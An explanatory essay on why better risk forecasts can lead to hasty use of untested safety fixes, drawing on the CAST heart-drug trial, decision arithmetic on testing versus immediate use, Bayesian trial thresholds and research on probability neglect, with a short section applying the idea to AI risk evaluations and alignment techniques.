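# When better risk forecasts lead to the hasty use of untested safety measures

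## What does it mean for a warning to bring on a hasty fix?

A good warning can save many lives. A warning can also push people into using a protective measure that nobody has properly tested, and the measure may itself do damage. This problem comes up in medicine, pest control, climate policy, software security and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) safety.

In a well-documented case from cardiology, doctors in the 1970s and 1980s knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, reasoning that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died, compared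 with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). This was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

The general pattern has five steps:

1. Someone detects a signal. In cardiology this was the extra beats, which a portable recorder could count.
2. The signal becomes a *risk forecast*: an estimate of how likely a danger is, how bad it would be and when it would come.
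3. The forecast creates pressure to act. A doctor who knows that a patient belongs to the high-risk group finds it hard to send that patient home with nothing.
4. A remedy is at hand. A measure for preventing a danger or reducing its harm is a *safety intervention*, or more shortly a fix.
5. People use the fix before anyone has tested it.

A fix is *untested* until someone has tried it under conditions that could show both whether it works and what harm it does. Researchers had run trials of the heart drugs, but Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* explains that those trials checked only whether the drugs reduced rhythm abnormalities, which they did. To test for harm as well, researchers had to count deaths. A test also covers only the people in it. The *Preliminary report* left open whether its result applied to other kinds of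 patient, and a 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that cardiologists later extended that result to many heart conditions the trial had never examined.

The deaths in the trial are an example of *side harm*, damage that an intervention does whether or not the danger arrives. The drug could kill a patient whose extra beats would never have become fatal.

The doctors were wrong to infer a cure from a prediction. People with extra heartbeats were at higher risk, but it didn't follow that stopping the extra beats would remove that risk. The forecast, however accurate, couldn't have shown whether it would.

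### What a "better" forecast is

People usually hope that better forecasts will lead to better preparation. For example, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) calls for faster development of AI forecasting tools so that society can see major challenges coming and prepare for them. But a forecast can improve in one way without improving in others.

*Calibration* is the absence of systematic error. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. *Precision* concerns who will be hit and when. Forecasting researchers use a related term, *resolution*, which the JWGFVR guide *Forecast verification* defines as the ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently. Pohle (2020) argues in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that calibration and resolution together characterise accurate forecasts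 of every type.

A made-up example shows how the two combine. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 30 will die within a year. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, takes the forecast probability for each patient, subtracts 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, squares the difference and averages the squares. Lower is better. For forecasts that sort patients into groups like these, the Murphy decomposition splits the score into three parts:

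Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on how common the event is. Here it is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291, for every forecaster.

| Forecast | Deaths that follow | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for everyone | 30 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 |
| 12% for 100 patients, 2% for the other 900 | 12 of 100, 18 of 900 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0282 |
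| 30% for everyone | 30 of 1,000 | 0.0729 | 0 | 0.1020 |

The forecaster who gives everyone a 3% risk of death is perfectly calibrated but of little use to a doctor deciding whom to treat. Picking out the 100 patients at 12% barely improves the score, since deaths are rare, but it lets the doctor focus on a group that will include 12 of the 30 deaths. JWGFVR makes the same distinction between a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, and its value, or how much it helps someone make a decision. The forecast from extra heartbeats was this kind of advance because it identified a group at higher risk, though it could not predict when any one patient would die.

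*Lead time* is the interval between the warning and the danger. More lead time usually helps, but the evidence can seem to show otherwise. Mercatus Center (2008) summarises a study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 in which warnings cut injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell with lead times of up to about 15 minutes, but with longer ones, more people died than with no warning at all. Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* reports that the researchers attributed this to a handful of the most severe storms, so the extra minutes themselves were probably harmless.

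Sounding more alarmed is not one of these improvements. The forecaster in the table who gives everyone a 30% chance of death is by far the most frightening and scores worst. Excessive alarm also does harm that the scores don't measure. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that expected deaths from a tornado are between 12% and 29% higher where the share of false alarms is one standard deviation higher.

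There is still a respectable case for some exaggeration. When missing an event would have very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, JWGFVR accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict it too often. That policy is reasonable as long as the response to a false alarm is cheap and harmless, but much less so when the response is an untested drug.

Some alarming forecasts are too vague to check. Harvey Fineberg, who studied the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu, notes in *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009) that an event can be called "possible" whether its odds are one in ten or one in a million. Putting a number on the danger doesn't necessarily help. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to exact-looking estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, though it grants that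 concrete evidence may come too late to act on.

### Haste and emergency

That last worry is why using an untested fix is sometimes right. The danger might arrive during the *test window*, the time an adequate test would take. *Hasty use* is using a fix before a test that was feasible and whose expected benefit exceeded the expected harm of waiting for it. If the danger will arrive next week and an adequate test takes a year, using the fix now may be a gamble, but it is not hasty. Nor is it hasty to skip a test that could finish in time but would teach too little to justify the lives lost during the wait. Both are justified emergency use, provided the fix can be expected to do more good than harm. Decision theory covers how to weigh the two formally.

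*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Prescribing the heart drugs widely without a trial that counted deaths was hasty from 1983 at the latest. *Testing Treatments* reports that the first systematic review of the accumulated trials, published that year, found no evidence that drugs of this kind reduced deaths, so a trial that counted them was clearly justified. Patients were dying throughout, and if the drugs had worked, every month of waiting would have meant more deaths. But a proper test was feasible. According to the archived trial summary *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, researchers began a pilot study in 1982, started the full trial in 1987,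 and stopped its encainide and flecainide arm about two years later, in April 1989. Some patients would also have received the drugs during a trial, as about half of those in CAST did.

This verdict rests on what doctors could have known in 1983, so it would stand even if the drugs had later turned out to be harmless. Likewise, a justified emergency measure can end badly or prove unnecessary. Fineberg compares early action against an unlikely catastrophe to insuring a house. Advising someone not to buy the insurance is bad advice, even though it will turn out to be right in most years.

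### When the warning is to blame

Haste that follows a warning may have some other cause. A company may have a product to sell, or a politician may need to be seen doing something, and either could seize on a warning that played no part in the decision. Three checks help to tell these situations apart:

- The warning came before the decision to use the fix.
- The people who made the decision cited the warning as a reason for it.
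- They skipped a feasible test, or cut it short, because of the warning.

The heart drugs pass the first two fairly easily. Large studies had linked abnormal heart rhythms to sudden death before the drugs came into wide use. A Japanese cardiology guideline, *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, describes sudden death after a heart attack as a serious social problem in Europe and the USA since the 1970s. It adds that doctors prescribed the drugs to suppress the extra beats, a sign of that danger, without verified evidence that this reduced sudden deaths.

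The third check is harder, but some evidence points to the warning as a cause. *Assumptions and the CAST trial*, a post on CHI Health's hospital blog, reports that when researchers proposed the trial, prominent cardiologists objected that giving a placebo to patients with frequent extra beats would be malpractice. If the post is right, belief in the danger and faith in the remedy led these cardiologists to oppose testing it. But a hospital blog is a thin source for such an important claim.

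There is more evidence for a commercial cause. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the story using research by the philosopher Bennett Holman. In this account, the US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could use a fall in extra beats as a cheaper stand-in. The cardiologist who led the panel had company support and blocked critical discussion. The regulator accepted the stand-in, although some of its own staff doubted that it was enough. The companies then promoted the drugs to doctors with reprints and seminars. Meanwhile, Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats set off sudden death, was warning that only a minority of patients needed to have the extra beats suppressed.

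Leefmann assumes Holman's account is correct for the sake of a philosophical argument and does not check it independently. But Testing Treatments also reports that some trials suggesting the drugs were lethal went unpublished for commercial reasons. The warning was probably a partial cause. It gave doctors their reason to prescribe, but the companies had a lot to do with the decision not to count deaths first. Lown's position supports this reading, because he took the danger as seriously as anyone and did not conclude that everyone with extra beats should get the drugs.

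### Trading one risk for another

The heart drugs are an extreme example of a very common problem. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which efforts to protect health and the environment created new dangers, a pattern known as the risk-risk trade-off. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, separates the "target risk" that a measure is meant to reduce from the "countervailing risk" that it increases. Side harm is one kind of countervailing risk. Another kind can arise when a ban on one pesticide leads farmers to use a more hazardous substitute.

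The balance of lives saved and lost can vary widely even within a single technology, such as airbags. According to official US figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers by 1997, or about 79 lives saved for each one lost. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved for each one lost.

Wiener pictures the choice as a curve on a graph, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. Weakening the airbags moves society along the curve, so fewer children die but more adults do. A "smart" airbag that protects both groups would put society on a new curve, further out. Wiener rejects both ignoring side effects and the rule "do no harm", which almost every useful measure would fail. The aim is the largest gap between the risk a measure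 removes and the risk it adds, allowing for the resources needed to estimate both. Nobody knows where an untested fix lies on the graph, and rushing to use it leaves less time to invent something like the smart airbag.

The idea is easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a safety rule can usually think of a side effect. Wiener concedes that people have exaggerated some trade-offs, and thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly helped more than they hurt.

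### Warnings and fixes in AI

An *AI risk evaluation* tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers check both what a model could do, such as carry out a cyberattack, and whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm.

An *alignment technique* is a method, usually a form of training, for making an AI model act as its developers intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

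An alarming evaluation can therefore act like the extra beats, and an alignment technique like the drug. Calibration, precision and lead time matter here too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on standard tests do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in real use, a weakness in both calibration and precision. On lead time, Bova built a model in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* to predict how far evaluations will lag behind the systems they are meant to assess.

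Even a clear warning would not settle how to respond. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that people who had dismissed the danger of AI might well draw the wrong lessons from a failure visible enough to persuade them. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers who get a worrying result to correct the underlying problem and avoid superficial changes that only improve the model's score on the available tests. The heart drugs had improved a score of that kind, the count of extra beats, while more of the patients died.

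## When is it right to use a fix before testing it?

Someone who has received a warning and has an untested fix to hand can do nothing, use the fix now, or test it first and use it only if it passes. Some simple arithmetic shows which choice does the least harm. It needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the danger comes
- f, the share of that chance that falls inside the test window
- q, the chance that the fix works
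- B, the loss it averts if it works and the danger comes
- h, the side harm if it doesn't work

Let L be the loss if the danger comes and nobody has any protection. Suppose for now that the test is free and never wrong, and that a danger arriving during the test catches everyone unprotected. The expected losses are then:

- Do nothing: p × L
- Use now: p × L − p × q × B + (1 − q) × h
- Test first: p × L − p × (1 − f) × q × B

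Using the fix now brings its full expected protection, p × q × B, but also the expected side harm, (1 − q) × h, which people suffer whether or not the danger comes. Testing first avoids the side harm, because a fix that fails never goes into use. But it protects only against a danger that comes after the test window, hence the factor 1 − f. Using the fix now is therefore better than testing first only if

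p × f × q × B > (1 − q) × h

The left side is the protection people lose by waiting. The right side is the side harm that a test would spare them.

In a made-up case where q is 0.6, B is 80 and h is 20, q × B is 48 and (1 − q) × h is 8. Skipping the test then makes sense only if p × f, the chance that the danger comes during the test window, is above 8/48, or one in six.

| p | f | p × f | Do nothing | Use now | Test first |
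|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 50 | **34** → second best | **30.8** → best |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 | **34** → best | 38 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 80 | 49.6 | **49.28** → best |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 20 | **18.4** → best | 19.04 |

The case for skipping the test depends on the chance that the danger arrives during it, which a forecast of only the overall probability leaves out. In this table, skipping the test is justified for the danger with a 20% chance of coming but not for the one with an 80% chance, because nearly all of the less likely danger's risk falls within the test window. A higher overall probability also doesn't always strengthen the case for haste. If new evidence raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 but all of the added risk lies beyond the test window, p × f stays at 0.10 and testing first remains better by the same 3.2 points.

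As with the heart drugs, the forecast doesn't change q. If the fix had a 30% chance of working instead of 60%, using it immediately would make sense only if the chance of danger during the test exceeded 58%.

### Tests that cost something or give wrong answers

Real tests take money and time, and may harm volunteers. Suppose the test in the table's first case subtracts 2 points. Doing nothing is then best if the fix has less than about a 6% chance of working, and using it immediately is best if the chance is above about 64%. Between those values, testing first is best.

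Doctors have long reasoned in this way about individual patients. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, order a diagnostic test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. McCardle's model, described in *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy*, applies the same structure when the uncertainty is about the value of a new technology rather than the patient's condition. The decision-maker adopts the technology above the upper threshold, rejects it below the lower one, and gathers information in between. The two thresholds converge as the uncertainty shrinks.

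Tests can also be wrong. A trial can pass a useless drug (a false positive, or Type I error) or fail a good one (a false negative, or Type II error). Drug researchers usually cap the chance of a false positive at 2.5% and recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing, known as the trial's power, according to *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). Both numbers are somewhat arbitrary and came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

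In the table's first case, a trial run to that convention is worse than no trial. Its expected loss is 34.8, compared with 34 for immediate use, mainly because it rejects one good fix in five. But if the same trial, with the same number of patients, accepted a 10% chance of a false positive, its power would rise to about 94% and its expected loss would fall to 32.8. So if the standard test's expected loss is too high in an emergency, loosening the test may be better than skipping it.

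### Harm that nobody can undo

The size of h depends a lot on whether people can stop using the fix when it goes wrong. If doctors noticed a drug's damage early and withdrew it, halving h to 10, immediate use in the first case would lead to a loss of 30, slightly less than with testing. A predator released into the wild is much harder to recall. If that raised h to 60, immediate use would lead to a loss of 50, the same as doing nothing.

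In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, showed why irreversible decisions call for extra caution when more information is on the way. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information, an owner who has waited can keep it for a total benefit of 320, which an owner who cleared it at once could never get. If it doesn't, the owner who waited can still clear it and get 140, compared with 60 for keeping it.

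The advantage comes from being able to act on what one learns. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines this option value as the difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it. He shows that it is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

In the made-up case, suppose people wait out the test window without running a test, then use the fix if the danger hasn't already struck. Their expected loss is 38, compared with 34 if they use the fix at once. Running the test while they wait lowers the loss to 30.8, so waiting is better than immediate use only because of what they learn. The option value is the 7.2 difference between waiting with and without the test.

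Some writers use "option value" for a different quantity. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who is waiting anyway, which is the 7.2, from the net value of keeping the option open. In the made-up case, the net value is only 3.2, the difference between testing first and using the fix now. If half of the danger falls inside the test window, the value of learning is 6, but the net value is zero because using the fix immediately is better. A positive option value in Fisher's sense therefore doesn't prove that people should wait.

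Economists have disagreed about how widely the 1974 result applies. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that it holds for all-or-nothing choices, but that later work found apparent exceptions when people can choose how much to invest. They argue that the real exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice. They claim that better prospects of learning favour the more flexible choice. That still allows for cases where waiting would do too much harm.

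Waiting can do irreversible harm, just as an untested fix can, so the decision should take both risks into account. The OECD chapter points out that delaying action on global warming avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, waiting for a trial to finish is irreversible for a patient who dies in the meantime.

### Using the fix on some people during the test

A decision-maker can also give the fix to some people while testing continues. If everyone faces the same risk, this has no advantage in the simple model. In the first case, treating half the population immediately gives an expected loss of 32.4, halfway between the losses from treating everyone immediately and from testing first.

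Partial use helps when some people face much more danger than others during the test window. Suppose that a fifth of the population has a 30% chance of harm in that time and everyone else has a 5% chance. The average is still 10%, but the high-risk group is well above the one-in-six cut-off. Treating that group now and making the others wait lowers the expected loss from 30.8 to about 29.5. A more precise forecast can therefore justify a small emergency programme even when the average risk is too low to justify one.

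Health economists distinguish "approval with research", where patients receive a treatment while researchers collect more data, from "only in research", where the decision is postponed until the data are in. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* recommends considering "only in research" when a treatment has large unrecoverable costs, when adoption would be hard to reverse, or when approval would damage the prospects for further research. That last problem is serious for any plan to use a fix now and test it later. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that a manufacturer may have less reason to supply more evidence once its treatment has been adopted.

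### How much evidence to demand

If a trial's false-positive limit can be too strict, regulators need a way to choose a better one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, use Bayesian decision analysis. They start with a probability that the drug works, estimate how much damage to health each kind of mistake would cause, and look for the trial design with the least expected damage.

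The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo sets out the method, with an assumed 50% chance that the drug works. Its expected cost is

½ × c₁ × (N × α + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γ × n)

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. The chance of a false positive is α, and the chance of a false negative is β. The harm per person is c₁ from a useless drug with side effects and c₂ from missing out on a good drug. The last term, γ × n, accounts for the delay that a larger trial causes.

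For c₁ they used 0.07, an estimate of the average severity of harm from medical treatment in the USA. For c₂ they used the severity of each disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. The best false-positive limit then varied widely:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best false-positive limit | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
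| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 6.0% | 1,744 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The version Isakov and colleagues published gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some milder ones.

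These limits depend on how bad the danger is, but hardly on when it will come. Time affects them only through γ, which the working paper sets at 0.00004, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each half is treated as 4% as harmful as rejecting a good drug outright. In an epidemic, the same delay could eliminate most of the drug's benefit.

Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, address this by combining the method with a model of how an infection spreads. They count a death as 100 times as bad as an infection, and use past success rates to give a new drug a 23% chance of working and a vaccine 40%. Some of their results, with trial sizes per group in brackets, were:

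| Outbreak | Limit for a drug | Limit for a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, each case infects 2 people, 0.1% infected at the start | 7.1% (242) | 13.6% (181) |
| The same, but each case infects 4 people | 17.3% (158) | 28.1% (111) |
| Each case infects 2 people, but only 0.01% infected at the start | 1.2% (399) | 2.3% (342) |
| Each case infects 2 people, 0.1% infected, as deadly as MERS | 35.3% (88) | 64.2% (27) |

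A better forecast is a reason for more testing if it comes early enough. When a trial starts while only 0.01% of people are infected, the best limit for a COVID-19 drug falls from 7.1% to 1.2%. More of the danger then comes after the test window, so researchers have time for a larger and stricter trial.

The figures for the deadliest outbreak need more caution, because a vaccine trial with 27 people in each group and a 64% chance of passing a useless product is barely a test. The only harm the model counts from approving a useless product is that people who think they are protected stop taking precautions. It has no term for direct injury from the drug or vaccine, although Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that a vaccine capable of triggering a dangerous immune reaction would need a stricter limit. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to any fix whose safety is in doubt.

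An adaptive trial can save time without accepting more false positives. Researchers check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough. For the 7.1% drug case, an adaptive trial needed an average of 135 patients per group to reject an ineffective drug and 148 to approve an effective one, compared with 242 in the fixed trial. The adaptive trial's false-positive rate was also slightly lower, at 5.8%.

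### Objections to looser limits

London and Kimmelman (2020), in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, reject the general idea that a crisis justifies lower scientific standards. McGill University's *COVID 19 treatments and vaccines* quotes their warning about false positives arising by chance, at a time when researchers had registered hundreds of clinical studies. If, as the epidemic model assumes, 23% of candidate drugs work and trials pass 90% of those, about 9% of approved drugs would be useless under a 2.5% limit on false positives, 21% under the 7.1% limit, and 57% under the 35.3% limit.

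Supporters of the Bayesian approach can reply that this is acceptable when the disease is deadly and the drugs are safe. That reply depends on how the model weighs the possible harms. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes a 1994 objection that the consequences of stopping a trial and recommending a treatment are too uncertain for anyone to value them meaningfully. It also raises the concern that, if a drug's chances are based on the record of similar drugs, a high past success rate could bias the new result and draw research towards fashionable areas. Still, a fixed 2.5% limit also involves a judgement about harms, and makes that judgement harder to see. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the usual limit, with 85% to 90% power, would suit a disease with a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied.

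Looser limits can also change which drugs companies choose to test. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models a company that knows more than the regulator about its product and decides whether a trial is worth paying for. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) puts the cost of final-stage trials at $50 million, a deliberately conservative figure. At that price, a company with a useless drug and a 2.5% chance of approval would expect to profit from a trial only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. With a 27.9% chance, that threshold would fall to about $180 million. More companies might then submit drugs they have little faith in, and the 50% chance of success that the 27.9% limit is based on would no longer hold.

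The same paper notes that lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers' reluctance to pay also discourage companies from selling useless drugs. In one setting it examines, it finds that the US regulator should loosen its limit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes an accelerated approval route through which the regulator already lets companies sell a drug on weaker evidence while the review continues.

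Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that withdrawing a drug already on sale can be difficult and disruptive. They suggest a temporary licence of one or two years for urgent needs, with regular reports to the regulator. The licence would expire unless the data collected by then justified a normal one, and the regulator could end it sooner if the product proved useless or unsafe.

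## Why can better information lead to worse decisions?

In theory, free information cannot lower the expected value of a careful decision-maker's choice. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an earlier argument that Hosiasson published in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

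Suppose a village faces a 30% chance of a flood this week. Villagers who stay lose 100 if the flood comes, and those who leave lose 20 whether it comes or not. Without more information, they should leave, because staying has an expected loss of 30.

Now suppose the villagers can read a river gauge for free. The gauge has a 40% chance of reading high, in which case the chance of a flood is 60%. Otherwise it reads low, and the chance of a flood is 10%. The villagers should leave if it reads high and stay if it reads low. Their expected loss is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10, or 14, instead of 20.

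Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general proof. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected value of act j given that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing beforehand. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still do what they would have done without it. It is larger if there is any chance that the result will lead them to a better choice.

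The theorem is about expected value, so accurate information can still be followed by a bad outcome. In the village, there is a 6% chance that the gauge reads low and the flood comes anyway. Staying is still the right decision after a low reading, but in this case the villagers lose 100, whereas without the gauge they would have left and lost 20.

Around 1950 the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever the stakes, only if the worse source is equivalent to the better one with random errors added. Many improved forecasts don't meet that standard. A forecast that is more precise about who will be affected, but vaguer about when, could help a doctor choosing patients but mislead an official deciding whether there is time for a trial.

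### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms spells out several conditions. Gathering the information must not change the thing it is about. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, Costello is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. The decision-maker must also expect to revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Finally, the information must be free, so a test that takes time during a danger does not meet the conditions.

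If people respond badly, even free and accurate information can make things worse. Suppose a high reading frightens the villagers into opening an untested spillway, with an expected loss of 50, when leaving would have meant a loss of only 20. Their average loss is now 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26, which is more than it would have been without the gauge.

People often fail to revise their beliefs correctly. In *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2001) describe asking thousands of people over the years to estimate quantities such as the length of the Congo River by giving a low and a high figure. The truth should have fallen outside that range only 2% of the time, but it did so more than a third of the time. Someone this overconfident will put too much trust in an early forecast or an untested fix.

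The theorem also covers only one decision-maker. When several people receive the same information, each may respond sensibly and all may still end up worse off.

### Reacting to how bad a danger sounds

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) named the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found this pattern when they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock in an imagined study. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as to avoid a 1% chance.

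Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, tried something closer to a real policy choice. They asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The average answers were:

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
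|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in risk made a fourfold difference in price with the plain description and almost none with the gruesome one. The price should have differed roughly tenfold too.

These experiments were small, with 13 to 20 students in each cell of the table, and a related finding did not replicate. In another study from the same 2001 paper, people offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star were more likely to choose the kiss when the chance of getting either was only 1%. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated that study with 7,218 people and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The repeated study tested pleasant outcomes, so it doesn't refute the shock result, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

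If probability neglect is real, people react almost equally to a 1% risk and a 99% risk, so they will make the same choice about skipping a test either way. This undermines the main benefit of a better forecast. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also cite research in which discussing an unlikely risk made people more worried, even when the discussion was mostly trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny.

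The resulting precautions can themselves be dangerous. During the sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the extra driving almost certainly raised these residents' overall risk of death.

Probability neglect can also lead to too little action. Sunstein notes that people may treat a risk as zero even when their lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial.

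### The urge to do something

*Action bias* is a preference for acting even when acting has no advantage. Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, tested for it with surveys in which people could help one of two natural sites. Respondents preferred improving one site to stopping the other from getting worse, even though the framing assigned these roles to the sites arbitrarily. Some chose to improve a site even when doing so caused a loss elsewhere.

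Patt and Zeckhauser's surveys on action bias are weaker evidence for a rush to use safety measures than the term suggests. People in the surveys were drawn to making gains, whereas a safety measure prevents a loss. Patt and Zeckhauser relate their finding to omission bias for losses, the tendency to prefer harm that comes from doing nothing over harm caused by acting. The survey choices were also hypothetical.

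*Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli and colleagues, 2007) is a well-known study of real decisions with money at stake. It analysed 286 penalty kicks and concluded that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre of the goal, though almost all of them dived. The paper suggested that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still because diving is the norm. But *Should I stay or should I go?* re-examined those kicks, along with others including 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, and concluded that the original finding was wrong.

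Studies like these fit better with the idea that people do what others expect of them than with the idea that people in general rush to act. A doctor may feel obliged to prescribe something for a worried patient, while an official who approves drugs may feel obliged to wait.

### How politics picks a fix

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can reinforce itself in public life. One person voices alarm, and others who know little about the subject take it as evidence. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable. Some people who doubt the danger keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to suffering. Public belief can then become much stronger than the evidence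 supports, and politicians respond to the belief.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may be an example. A presidential commission estimated that it caused less than one statistical death, yet Patt and Zeckhauser wrote in a 2001 chapter that its visibility effectively ended construction of new nuclear plants in the USA.

But the same process can push governments into useful action. The chapter also recounts that countries signed an ambitious treaty to protect the ozone layer only after scientists had identified a "hole" over Antarctica. "Hole" was a less accurate description than a fall in the concentration of molecules, but people could picture it. *Story of Availability Campaigns* (2009) argues that such campaigns can move a stagnant legislature to pass laws it otherwise would not have passed. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns can do good. To guard against the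 harmful ones, they want measures such as more insulation for civil servants from sudden public demands and a scientific database that anyone can easily consult.

The remedy a government adopts depends on more than alarm. The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: problems that get attention, proposals that specialists have been working on, and political conditions such as elections. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly. Advocates who have been waiting with a proposal then offer it as a solution to the current problem, though it was sometimes designed for a different one.

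When a warning creates a brief opportunity to act, a proposal that already has a draft law, a manufacturer or a budget behind it has an advantage over a better one that needs two more years of trials. Supporters of the ready proposal also have a reason to resist testing it, since the opportunity may pass before the results come in. A warning can therefore lead to haste even if everyone involved has an accurate idea of the danger.

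A public warning also adds to the pressure to act, because an official who does nothing will be easy to blame if the danger arrives. An official who uses an untested fix can at least say they tried, and any harm the fix causes may be hard to distinguish from harm caused by the danger itself. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect overreaction to be especially likely when the people responsible can get credit for responding.

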